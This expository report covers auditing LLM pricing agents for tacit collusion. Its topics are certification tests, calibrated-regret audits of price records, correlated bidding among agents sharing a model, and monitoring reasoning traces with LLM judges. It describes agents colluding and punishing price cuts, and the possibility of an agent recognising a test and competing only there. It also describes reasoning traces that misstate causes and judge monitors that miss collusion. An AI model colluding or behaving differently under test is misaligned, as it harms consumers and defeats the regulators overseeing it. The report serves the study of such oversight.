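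The agent would have to face copies of itself as well as scripted rivals with known collusive and competitive strategies. A collusive rival makes the test hard to pass because colluding with it can be profitable. In the market of the numerical example, an agent whose rival copies its previous price earns 3,600 per round if it keeps its price at 8 and 3,200 if both settle at 6. A competent agent told to maximise long-run profit would keep its price at 8 and fail. The certificate would therefore require companies to give up profit that the law mostly allows human managers to earn through tacit collusion. Riemer and colleagues accept this unequal treatment because the law's tolerance is based on a practical difficulty that software removes.

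The tests would have to stay off the public internet, and certifiers would have to replace them frequently. Otherwise developers could optimise a model for the tests. Even if the tests are secret, an agent might recognise a simulation, compete during it, and return to high prices in a real shop. Riemer and colleagues raise this possibility but did not observe it. They compare it to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

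Some researchers doubt that reading an agent's answers or reasoning would reveal whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. They propose examining the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, for signs that it represents the situation as a test, and then pushing those numbers in the opposite direction. This requires direct access to the model, which ordinary online services don't provide. A more modest precaution is to make the simulation harder to recognise, for example by using the shop's real product descriptions and past sales, because a market with two sellers, a cost of 1 and unchanging demand looks like a textbook exercise.

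A certificate would also apply only to a fixed prompt template. An added system prompt, further training or a change to the model's activations would void it. The difference between prompts P1 and P2 supports this rule, since a sentence or two of ordinary business advice changed prices substantially. But the model also reads the agent's notes to itself, which after several months in a shop may contain plans that no certifier saw. Periodic tests that start from a copy of the agent's current notes and price history would cover this gap.

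The scope of a certificate determines how often companies would need a new one. A narrow certificate might cover one product, prompt, price range and region, while a broad one might cover a model in all its uses. Riemer and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about broad certificates because their method of steering a model towards competitive prices worked at several price scales and in a second family of models. But Tran and Yu found that Qwen3-8B is sensitive to the currency scale, so a certificate earned with prices in dollars might not hold for the same agent with prices in pesos.

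Critics could reply that models change too quickly for such testing, and that companies should deploy agents gradually while authorities monitor them. Riemer and colleagues answer that monitoring works only if somebody can observe violations, and that agents which collude tacitly leave no evidence of an agreement. This is a strong argument against relying on evidence of intent, but a weaker one against monitoring in general, because an authority that suspects a deployed agent could obtain a copy and test it with a forced price cut.

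### Do simulated results carry over to real markets?

The most basic objection to all these tests is that simulated markets are artificial. Real sellers face uncertain demand, differing costs, regulators and concerns about their reputation, and new competitors may appear at any time. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simple market leaves out many real complexities. Some economists also question whether the simulations capture collusion at all. According to a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, sceptics such as Schwalbe object that they do not use the canonical model of collusion. Forced price cuts partly answer this objection because they test for the punishments that economic theory relies on, as well as for high prices.

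Riemer and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that simulated markets are too simple. First, they argue that it would rule out every finding from simulation and most market analysis, since all analysis simplifies. Second, they argue that simple markets probably understate the problem. Real markets have predictable seasons, stable groups of competitors and persistent demand, all of which help human sellers coordinate. If agents can keep prices high without these aids, they should do at least as well with them.

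The first reply justifies using simulations to show that a risk exists, but certifying an agent means making the stronger claim that it will compete in a particular market. The second reply is plausible but untested, because real markets also have features that disrupt coordination, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Results do not always carry over, even from one simulated market to another. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes tests in which one producer was forced to deviate in three versions of a simulated power market. With low demand and large cost differences between producers, the others lowered their bids, which made the deviation less profitable, and then returned to their earlier bids. With low demand and medium cost differences, two producers reacted strongly and a third barely changed its bids. With medium demand and large cost differences,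 no clear punishment followed. A different producer deviated in this third version, so demand may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, an auditor who tested only one version could have reached the wrong conclusion about another.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If an agent punishes price cuts in a simulation, it is capable of doing so, and its owner has a reason to change it. If it passes, the result covers only the situations that the tester tried. No tester can try them all, because even two sellers with 20 possible prices each can produce about $10^{26}$ different sequences of prices in ten rounds.

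### A simulation tool for competition authorities

Neves and Bussmann work on the Cerebro Project at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, and offer their software to other authorities to explore when pricing agents might collude. They adapted an earlier simulation program to use models from several providers, and built a prototype web page that shows prices and strategies as the simulation runs. In the basic set-up, two agents see the last 20 rounds and revise their strategies every 20 rounds. A run of 400 rounds cost about \$0.18 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and \$1.51 with Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model.

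The agents ran in English and Portuguese in the market from the numerical example, where the competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. Without communication, the two Gemini agents had median prices of 6.80 and 6.20 in English and 7.10 and 7.00 in Portuguese. Sabiá-3, which ran only in Portuguese, had medians of 7.49 and 7.36. When the prompt encouraged agents to explore prices actively, the Gemini medians rose to 7.30 for both sellers in English and 8.30 for both in Portuguese.

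Neves and Bussmann treat these prices as evidence of tacit collusion, but they did not force a price cut. One of their runs suggests that high prices need not involve punishment. In that run, which used the prompt that encouraged exploration, one Sabiá-3 agent had a median price of 7.01 and the other 8.90. At those prices, the more expensive seller earned about 2,200 per round and could have earned about 3,600 by charging 6.25. Its rival undercut it heavily, but it neither retaliated nor competed for the lost customers.

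In another version, the agents could talk before they set prices. Two English-speaking Gemini agents discussed price collusion and agreed to raise prices in steps of \$0.05 to \$0.10, while stating that they did not want explicit collusion. Their median prices were 6.79 and 6.82, lower than the 7.30 they had reached without talking. The Portuguese-speaking pair's prices fell to 4.95 and 5.44, below the competitive price. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that prices rose above the competitive level in every scenario.

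The comparisons between languages and prompts rest on runs that Neves and Bussmann selected as representative, so readers cannot tell how much of a difference is due to chance. More runs would fix this, and at Neves and Bussmann's prices, 40 runs with a forced price cut and 40 without would cost only about \$14 with Gemini 2.0 Flash or \$121 with Sabiá-3. The tool currently tests a model inside the researchers' own prompt and memory. Before using it to audit a company, an authority would have to adapt it to connect the company's own agent, with the notes and data that agent uses in its shop.

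## Can sales and price records show that an agent is not competing?

An authority could examine the prices an agent has charged and the sales that followed, instead of simulating a market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) presents such an audit. The auditor needs neither the agent's code nor its rivals' prices, and the records cover the situations the agent actually faced.

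### Why a high price proves little

In the standard market, two sellers whose items cost 1 to make have a monopoly price of about 1.925. The competitive price would also be about 1.925 if the items cost 1.53, or if they cost 1 but buyers were less willing to switch, with $\mu$ at 0.60 instead of 0.25. An outsider who sees both sellers charging 1.925, but doesn't know their costs or how willing their buyers are to switch, cannot tell a perfect cartel from ordinary competition.

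Price movements are ambiguous too. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, whose prices rise and fall together without collusion because demand is higher during the week. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) also describes the difficulty of separating strategic price changes from responses to demand or remaining capacity. Sales records are not enough for its proposed solution, in which the authority queries the pricing program to see what it would charge in each state of the market.

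*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for using prices alone. It suggests comparing sellers' price series with simulated series from competing and colluding algorithms, which differ substantially from each other. But simulating those series for a real market still requires assumptions about its demand and costs.

### Calibrated regret

The audit by Hartline, Long and Zhang estimates how much profit a seller passed up, rather than comparing its prices with a competitive benchmark. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given what its rivals are doing, while a colluding seller passes up profit it could earn in the current period by undercutting them.

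Suppose a seller with unit cost $c$ charged $p_t$ in period $t$, over $T$ periods. Let $x_t(p)$ be the number of units it would have sold in that period at price $p$, with its rivals' prices unchanged. A replacement rule $\sigma$ assigns a substitute to each price the seller used, such as "7 whenever it charged 8". Calibrated regret is the average gain per period from the best such rule:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

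For example, a seller has a cost of 2 and can charge 5, 7 or 8. Over ten periods, it charges 8 in the six busy periods and 5 in the four quiet ones.

| Period | Number | Price charged | Sales at 5 / 7 / 8 | Profit at 5 / 7 / 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 6 | 8 | 1,200 / 800 / 600 | 3,600 / 4,000 / 3,600 |
| Quiet | 4 | 5 | 400 / 0 / 0 | 1,200 / 0 / 0 |

In the quiet periods, the seller could not have earned more by charging a price other than 5. In each busy period, it would have earned 400 more by charging 7 instead of 8. The total gain is 2,400 over ten periods, which is a calibrated regret of 240 per period. A seller that charged 7 in busy periods and 5 in quiet ones would have no regret, even if its rival's prices rose and fell at the same times.

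A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Here the best fixed price is 5, which would have earned 26,400 over the ten periods, the same as the seller earned. Its best-in-hindsight regret is zero, although it overcharged in every busy period. The seller knows when demand is high, and the profit it gains from using that knowledge offsets what it loses by overcharging. Hartline, Long and Zhang reject the simpler measure because of a similar case, in which one seller can recognise customers who are unwilling to pay much.

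Both measures hold the rivals' prices fixed, so the risk that a price cut would start a price war does not excuse a high price. In the standard market, a seller that always charges the monopoly price alongside its rival has a calibrated regret of about 7.4 per round, the amount it would gain by undercutting once. At the competitive price, its regret is zero. The audit uses this difference to detect tacit collusion without needing to observe any punishment.

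A seller can keep its own regret low whatever its rivals do, and established learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to do so. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the definition also covers sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes, as well as those that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat. If every seller's regret shrinks toward zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller would gain by replacing any of its prices with another, even given what that price reveals about the other sellers' prices.

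Correlated prices are therefore allowed, which conflicts with some recent legislation. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticise laws in California and New York that try to suppress implicit communication between pricing algorithms. They prove that for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which the history of play always contains information that a player can profit from. A rule against all such information would then also forbid learning to compete. But the proof shows only that such games exist, and the paper cites work on some forms of price competition in which learning algorithms settle at the Nash price, where no such information remains.

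### Estimating sales at prices the seller did not charge

In the example, the auditor knew what the seller would have sold at 7, but real records contain sales only at the price charged. To estimate sales at other prices, Hartline, Long and Zhang require the seller to choose its prices partly at random. The seller must record, for every period, the probability of each possible price, the price it drew and the resulting sales.

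Suppose that in busy periods the seller draws its price at random, choosing 8 with probability 0.8, and 7 and 5 with probability 0.1 each. To estimate sales at a price of 7, the auditor divides sales by the probability whenever the seller draws 7, so 800 units are recorded as 8,000. When the seller draws another price, the auditor records 0. The average is $0.1 \times 8{,}000 = 800$, which is the correct sales figure for a price of 7. The auditor needs no model of the market because the busy periods in which the seller charges 7 are chosen purely at random.

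However, the estimates are very noisy. Over ten busy periods, the seller might never draw 7, giving an estimate of 0, or might draw it twice, giving 1,600. The rarer a price is, the more periods the auditor needs. The original audit therefore requires the seller to give every price on its list at least a minimum probability in every period. If an algorithm doesn't do this, the seller can add a step that occasionally replaces its choice with a random price. With ten prices and a minimum of 1 per cent each, this step would replace the algorithm's choice in one period in ten. Hartline, Long and Zhang show that the loss in profit is small if the minimum is small, as long as the algorithm still works well when it misses some periods.

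The seller must also convince the auditor that it drew its prices from the recorded probabilities. Hartline, Long and Zhang think this is feasible with modern cryptography. Whether the law should require companies to keep and hand over such records is a separate question.

### Unknown costs

The auditor usually knows only a range that contains the seller's cost, so the audit uses the cost in that range that gives the seller the lowest calibrated regret. This lowest value is called plausible calibrated regret.

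If the seller's cost in the example could be between 1 and 3, the value most favourable to the seller is 3. Charging 7 instead of 8 in a busy period would then gain only 200, so the plausible regret is 120 instead of 240. If the range extended to 5, the plausible regret would be zero, because 8 is at least as profitable as 7 in the busy periods once the cost reaches 4. The outcome can therefore depend on how wide a range the auditor accepts.

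Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that some colluders will pass their audit, either by acting as if their costs were higher or by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. They argue that existing law has the same gap, because courts cannot observe sellers' intentions either. The audit also assumes that a seller's costs stay the same, which is unrealistic for a shop whose supplier changes its prices. They contrast it with a test for procurement auctions by Chassang and colleagues (2022), which allows costs to vary and has been used on real bidding data. That test requires every participant's bids.

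### What a pass guarantees

The auditor sets a regret threshold $r$ and an error rate $\alpha$. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ passes and one whose plausible regret is at least $2r$ fails, each with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A seller between these two cases may pass or fail. The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret before comparing it with $2r$, so a seller with too few records fails even if it competes.

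The following number of periods is enough for the guarantee:

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^{2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ is the highest of them and $\underline{\pi}$ is the minimum probability. The formula measures regret per potential customer, which is about 0.074 for a seller at the monopoly price in the standard market. With ten prices up to 2 and a minimum probability of 1 per cent, the auditor would need roughly 50 billion periods to be 95 per cent sure of failing this seller. At one price per second, that is more than 1,500 years.

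This figure is a worst-case bound that holds however demand changes. A test that assumed more about demand could need far less data. But the audit's margin of error currently comes from the same calculation, so a competitive seller would also have to wait. In their 2025 follow-up, Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the bound is large and say the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

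### The 2025 refinement

The follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), drops the requirement that a seller have some chance of using every price. A shop may have innocent reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The refined audit applies the minimum probability only to prices the seller uses, and makes the least favourable assumption about the rest.

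That assumption relies on a seller normally selling no more at a higher price than at a lower one. If the seller sometimes charges 5 in busy periods but never 7, the auditor assumes that it would sell as much at 7 as at 5, which in the example is 1,200 units instead of the true 800. If the seller never charges any lower price, the auditor assumes that every potential customer would buy. The resulting figure is pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the records. Hartline and colleagues prove that an audit which reliably fails sellers with lasting regret cannot be more lenient than this. Gaps in the records therefore count against the seller, which has to supply the evidence that it competes.

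They also strengthen the case against best-in-hindsight regret. The earlier argument depended on a seller with private knowledge of demand, but the new one uses two sellers without such knowledge in an unchanging market. One runs a common type of learning algorithm that favours whichever price has the best cumulative record, and the other can steer it into charging above the competitive level in a substantial share of periods. Both sellers earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium, yet their best-in-hindsight regret tends to zero, so an authority using that standard would pass both.

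An opponent can also steer some algorithms with low calibrated regret, but then the opponent's own calibrated regret stays high. Two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret and keep charging supracompetitive prices. An authority relying on this result would have to audit every seller in the market, because the seller that fails the audit may be the one responsible for the high prices.

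The audit can still pass a seller that charges inflated prices if the auditor does not know the seller's costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested it on a simple form of Q-learning, with two sellers whose costs were 0.10 and 0.20. After a million rounds, the sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, twice the example threshold of 0.006, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. The seller would therefore fail if the auditor knew its cost well and pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible. The algorithm had settled on prices that would suit a seller with higher costs, although nobody had programmed it with a false cost.

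This comparison leaves out the margin of error. With 19 possible prices and random exploration in only 1 per cent of rounds, the formula gives a margin of about 150 at 95 per cent confidence. No price in the simulation exceeds 0.95, so no seller could have passed under the full rule. The simulation shows that uncertainty about costs can hide collusion, but it does not show that the complete audit works with a million rounds of data.

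To address the cost problem, Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest combining two approaches from US antitrust law. Failing the audit would be illegal in itself, as price-fixing is under a per se rule. Investigators would also examine the particular market to narrow the range of plausible costs, as they do under the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's effects in context. Companies that supply pricing software could also be required to log the costs their customers enter.

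### Does the audit suit LLM agents?

The audit measures the right behaviour. According to Bichler and colleagues, an LLM agent may decline a profitable price cut because it expects the cut to lower its rival's future prices. Forgoing that profit produces calibrated regret. The audit is also based on what happened in a particular run, including any influence from the agent's notes to itself.

The main obstacle is the limited information in the records. An LLM agent usually outputs one price without probabilities, and even the refined audit can greatly overestimate such an agent's regret. For example, an agent that always charges the competitive price of 1.473 in the standard market earns 22.30 per round. The records don't show how much it would sell at a lower price, so the auditor must assume that at 1.45 it would sell to all 100 potential customers and earn 45. Its pessimistic regret is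 then at least 22.7 per round, more than its entire profit, although its true regret is zero.

Some LLM agents do state probabilities, such as some of those in Bichler and colleagues' simulations. In one version, the model updates its probabilities every 25 periods, and the software draws each price from them. The log then contains the data needed for the audit, as long as the probabilities of the prices used are not too small. These agents moved towards competitive prices, so the design that is easiest to audit may also be the one that least needs auditing.

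For agents that output a single price, the software could add the random step described earlier. But the guarantee that this costs little applies to algorithms that tolerate missed periods, and nobody has shown that LLM agents do. The random prices would enter the agent's history, and both the agent and its rivals might react to them. Another option is to estimate the probability of each price by sending the model the same prompt many times. This works only if the company has saved the full prompt and can still run the same version of the model, and it doesn't help if the model always gives the same price.

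Hartline, Wang and Zhang also suggest that, if a seller has not recorded probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears over a stretch of time. This is accurate only if the seller's pricing changes slowly, and they leave open how to check that from data. The assumption is riskier for an LLM agent than for an algorithm that learns in small steps, because the agent might change its pricing abruptly after writing a new plan in its notes.

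A failure is also harder to interpret, because a seller can fail by pricing too low as well as too high. In the earlier numerical example, where the competitive price is 6, two sellers that both charge 7 each have a regret of 112.50 per round, which is what each would gain by lowering its price to 6.25. Two sellers that both charge 5 have the same regret, because each would gain the same amount by raising its price to 5.75. Hartline, Wang and Zhang do not consider it a problem that sellers who merely price badly fail, since good algorithms are readily available. This matters more for LLM agents, because some price below the competitive level, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did under prompt P2 in Garra's experiment. An auditor could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the best replacement prices are higher or lower than those the seller charged.

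Nobody appears to have run either version of the audit on an LLM pricing agent. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) measures a related kind of regret, against the best prices an all-knowing seller could have set, but this tests an agent's skill at pricing, not whether it is competing. A first trial would need no new experiments. Researchers who run simulations know the demand formula, so they could calculate calibrated regret directly from existing price logs. For example, two agents that charged 1.689 in every round, the average for GPT-4 under P2, would each have a regret of about 1.5 per round, or 5 per cent of their profit. Such a trial would show how LLM agents score, but not whether an auditor could estimate the score from a real shop's records.

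### Coordination that one seller's records cannot show

Both audits examine each seller separately. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can miss coordination between agents. It studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so the agents are buyers and their collusion harms the seller by lowering the price.

The seller's revenue depends on how the bids move together as well as how high each tends to be. Suppose two bidders are each equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 1. If their bids are independent, the higher one averages 2/3. If their bids are always equal, it averages 1/2. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so one bidder's history can't be used to tell them apart. The same arithmetic would apply to shoppers who buy from the cheapest of several shops, because when prices move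 together, shoppers lose the benefit of one shop being cheap while another is expensive. Xu and colleagues do not study that case.

If coordination leaves each bidder's own pattern of bids exactly as it would be under competition, a test of one bidder's history provably flags a colluding bidder no more often than an honest one, however much data it uses. The proof assumes that the influence the bidders share is fresh in each round. If it persisted, it would leave a trace in each bidder's own series. In simulation, tests that compare pairs of bidders detect the coordination.

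The claim about calibrated regret is weaker. Coordinated bidders have regret, so the audit could in principle detect them. But honest bidders also have regret if their bids vary in ways that are not fully profitable, and in the simulations the coordinated bidders never had more. A threshold loose enough to pass the honest bidders would then pass the coordinated ones too. Xu and colleagues checked this across several set-ups but have not proved it in general. It also depends on the unexplained variation in bids being error rather than a sensible response to information the auditor lacks.

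Agents could become coordinated in this way without anyone intending it, because two companies may use the same model. Xu and colleagues had 20 models from 19 developers bid under three prompts each, then removed the part of each bid that the order's features could explain. At a temperature setting of 0.3, which makes the models' answers only slightly random, the remaining parts of two agents' bids had an average correlation of 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) when the agents used the same model, and 0.0001 when they used different models. The same-model correlation fell as the temperature rose, and was roughly zero at 1.0 and above.

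A correlation of 0.053 is small, and Xu and colleagues do not estimate how much it would cost the seller. Their estimates of harm come from a different market, the auctions in which specialised firms called builders compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They calculate that five coordinated bidders could take between 4.6 and 10.6 per cent of the sellers' revenue in those auctions, but at much higher correlations of about 0.50 and 0.90. The paper acknowledges that the builders do not run language models. The evidence therefore supports a weak link between agents that share a model, but whether that link does noticeable harm is unknown.

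The Ethereum data also show why comparing pairs of bidders is difficult in practice. Over 24 days and 77,684 bids, many pairs were highly correlated for lawful reasons, often because one operator ran several bidding identities. Even after Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could identify as having a common operator, an authority would have needed a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to flag only 5 per cent of the remaining pairs. Longer observation would not lower the threshold, because the correlations are real. The correlation they found between agents sharing a model is about a tenth of the lowest such threshold.

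One recommendation is to count the independent operators in a market instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. On one day of data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 identifiable operators or unattached bidders. Grouping the identities this way raised the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squares of market shares, from 0.066 to 0.228. That is equivalent to a drop from about 15 equally sized competitors to between four and five. Adding groups inferred from similar bidding raised the index to 0.278. The operator labels covered only half the builders in the wider data for that day, so the true concentration is uncertain.

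Counting the operators of LLM pricing agents would reveal a company that runs several apparently competing shops, but not two separately owned shops whose agents use the same model, as in the LLM experiment. The correlation of 0.053 is far too weak to group those two shops by behaviour. An authority concerned about shared models would also have to find out which model each shop uses, which sales and price records do not show.

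## Does an agent's written reasoning reveal collusion?

Sales and price records show what an agent charged, but not why. Most LLM pricing agents also write text before they post a price, and a company can save it cheaply. An authority could then check the text for signs of collusion, or have another model do so. Q-learning programs produce no such text, because they store only a table of numbers.

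An agent's written reasoning can take several forms. Some models work through a problem before they answer, while others explain their choice because the prompt asks them to. Many agents also write notes to themselves for the next round. The term "reasoning trace" covers all of these, but a finding about one form may not hold for another.

### Plans about price wars

The best evidence that an agent's written reasoning matters comes from the plans GPT-4 agents wrote in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans from all 42 runs mentioned a price war. Using software that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, Fish and colleagues found that 221 of the 239 were closer to example sentences about avoiding a price war than to examples about starting one. Agents with prompt P1, which led to higher prices, wrote about 60 per cent of those 221 sentences,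 but slightly less than half of all the sentences in the plans.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues restored each run to the start of an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and let it set a price. One of the three sentences they used included the instruction to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". Over 3,024 trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, about 9 per cent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

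In a further 4,032 trials, Fish and colleagues deleted the same notes but inserted sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. Deleting the notes could have changed prices by itself, but the deletion was the same in both experiments, so the wording of the inserted sentences must explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Both experiments measured only the next price, in rounds 2 to 13, so they do not show how long the effect lasts.

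At least some of the text therefore influences the price, which is the main argument for reading traces. But searching for suspicious phrases may not work. Fewer than one in a hundred of the about 25,200 plans from the 42 runs mentioned a price war, although average prices were above the Nash level under both prompts. Inserting the price-war sentences also had a smaller effect under P1 (0.020) than under P2 (0.058). Fish and colleagues suggest that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not write this in their plans.

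Fish and colleagues sorted all the sentences in the plans into 20 groups by meaning. Sentences about undercutting and exploring came disproportionately from P2 plans, and those about keeping prices within a profitable range came disproportionately from P1 plans. An authority could use such differences to compare large numbers of agents. But a shopkeeper with no thought of collusion might also plan to keep prices where they have been profitable. Some of the text also had no bearing on pricing, such as a group of sentences about reducing production costs, which the agents had no way to do.

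### Comparing stated causes with actual ones

A trace can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into questions and found that reasoning models that used a hint often mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. Lee and Park, in *Faithful yet Collusive*, looked for a similar mismatch in pricing agents. They had copies of nine models compete in pairs in the standard market for 300 rounds, and eight also competed in groups of three. The agents reasoned step by step before setting each price. One prompt asked them only to maximise long-run profit, and the other added that a lower price may increase sales.

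Lee and Park use "faithfulness" in two senses. One is structural faithfulness, which measures whether the causes an agent describes match those in the data. For the two-seller markets, they had another language model list every claim in each reasoning trace that one thing affects another, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales". They then tested statistically for the same links in the data, mainly by checking whether past values of one quantity help to predict another. The comparison covers four quantities: the agent's own price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit.

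The score combines the overlap between the two sets of links with their agreement on direction:

$$C = \frac{3J + 2\varphi + 1}{6}$$

Here $J$ is the number of links that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either, and $\varphi$ is the share of common links for which the same quantity is the cause in both sets. Suppose an agent's traces contain three links and the data contain three, with two in common. Then $J$ is 2/4, because there are four different links. If both common links have the same cause in the traces and the data, $\varphi$ is 1 and the score is 0.75. GPT-5 had a $J$ of 0.917, a $\varphi$ of 0.935 and a score of 0.937.

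The second sense is intent faithfulness. Lee and Park used keywords to label each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled each price competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if above it, and neutral if about equal. Intent divergence compares the proportions of the three labels in the traces with those in the prices. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the traces and prices have no labels in common.

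The table gives the two-seller results, averaged over both prompts. The recalculated profit index corrects an error in the published one.

| Model | Profit index (published) | Profit index (recalculated) | Structural faithfulness | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
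| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.30 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.38 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.67 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The published index uses the wrong benchmark profits. Lee and Park give the Nash and monopoly profits as 0.183 and 0.316 per potential customer, but the demand formula they describe gives 0.223 and 0.3375. This error explains why the index reached 1.161 in some rounds, even though two sellers can never jointly earn more than the monopoly profit. Correcting the benchmarks does not change the order of the models, but it lowers GPT-5's index by almost half and puts Mistral 7B below the competitive level.

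Lee and Park conclude that collusion and faithfulness are unrelated. The most collusive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has one of the lowest structural faithfulness scores, while GPT-5 has the highest and still earns more than the Nash profit. They report a correlation of −0.30 (p = 0.43) between the models' ranks on the profit index and their ranks on structural faithfulness, but the figures in their results table give +0.50 (p about 0.17). With only nine models, neither value is reliably different from zero. But excluding Claude Sonnet 4.5 would raise the positive correlation to +0.95.

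Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score may result from the method. Like the regressions on past prices, the statistical tests can detect a reaction only if prices move. In a three-seller run that Lee and Park plot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and kept it there, so the data could not have confirmed a claim in its traces that it would match any cut. GPT-5's prices in the corresponding run collapsed and then recovered, which gave the tests much more price movement to analyze. The traces of a stable cartel could therefore appear less faithful than those of an unstable one, even if both described the agents' reasoning equally well.

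A high structural score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Several of the possible links are properties of the market, not of the agent's decisions. For example, an agent that writes "a lower price increases my sales" can gain credit because the demand formula makes this true, regardless of why the agent chose its price. The score also counts a claim even if it appears in only 5 of 300 rounds. When Lee and Park required a claim to appear in 30 per cent of rounds, GPT-5's score fell from 0.94 to 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.68 to 0.50.

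### Would a monitor have caught these agents?

The paper's experiment measures faithfulness, which is whether an agent's text matches its behaviour. To test the subtitle's claim that monitoring of reasoning "cannot detect" collusion in these markets, it would have to measure whether a monitor flags the agents that collude and no others. An agent that colludes and accurately describes what it is doing is faithful, and it should also be the easiest to catch.

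The Claude models' written reasoning may reveal collusion. According to Lee and Park, when these models stated cooperative intent, they also priced cooperatively, and a regulator could identify the coordination from the reasoning alone. But they see a difficulty, because no mismatch between words and prices would prompt the regulator to look. This is a problem for a monitor that searches for inconsistencies, but not for one that reads every trace for its content.

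The traces of the six open-source models contained no cooperative language, and with the corrected profit index, none of the six earned more than the Nash profit in the two-seller markets. Lee and Park present the lack of cooperative language as a gap between words and behaviour, but a search for such language would have correctly passed all six models. It might also have flagged both Claude models. It is harder to tell whether it would have flagged GPT-5, because Lee and Park report how far its words differed from its prices, not how often its traces expressed cooperative intent.

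The intent measure cannot establish whether an agent's written reasoning reveals collusion either, because it treats a stable cartel as neutral. If two sellers both charge 1.925 in every round, neither price is above the other, so every price counts as neutral. An agent that wrote only neutral text while maintaining the monopoly price would have an intent divergence of zero. The measure also compares proportions over the whole run, so an agent could write cooperatively in the first half and price cooperatively only in the second without affecting its score.

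A direct test would use prices to classify runs as collusive or competitive, give a monitor only the traces, and count how many of each it flags. Both counts matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents collude, and a monitor flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag 40 colluding agents and 95 innocent ones, so about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong. In the team experiments in *Colosseum*, agents often wrote about colluding without doing so, which suggests that such mistakes could be common. Lee and Park did not carry out a test of this kind, though their 66 two-seller runs contain the material for one.

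### LLM judges

Riemer and colleagues came closer to testing a monitor. They gave the reasoning of their DeepSeek-R1 agents to other language models, which acted as judges, and asked whether the agent was colluding with its competitor over prices. They used the probability that a judge assigned to "Yes" as the measure of suspected collusion. Each experimental condition produced 12,000 traces, often thousands of words long, so human review was impractical. The researchers instead spot-checked the judges' assessments and thought the assessments largely made sense.

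The first judge's average suspicion was 34 per cent under the ordinary instruction to maximise profit and 42 per cent when the prompt explicitly told the agents to collude. Its average score on a separate scale from 1 to 10 rose from 3.4 to 6.4. The judge could therefore detect at least some collusion when the agents had been told to collude.

The researchers then altered the model's internal computations while it reasoned, which made the agents compete or collude more strongly under the same instructions. Their profit index ranged from 0.01, almost exactly competitive, to 0.78, but the judge's suspicion stayed between 32 and 34 per cent. Riemer and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven judges from several developers, and none became more suspicious as the agents became more collusive. One judge, Llama-3.3-70B, became less suspicious. It gave the near-competitive agents an average of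 7.6 out of 10 for likely collusion and the most collusive ones 3.2, so an authority that relied on it would have investigated the wrong companies.

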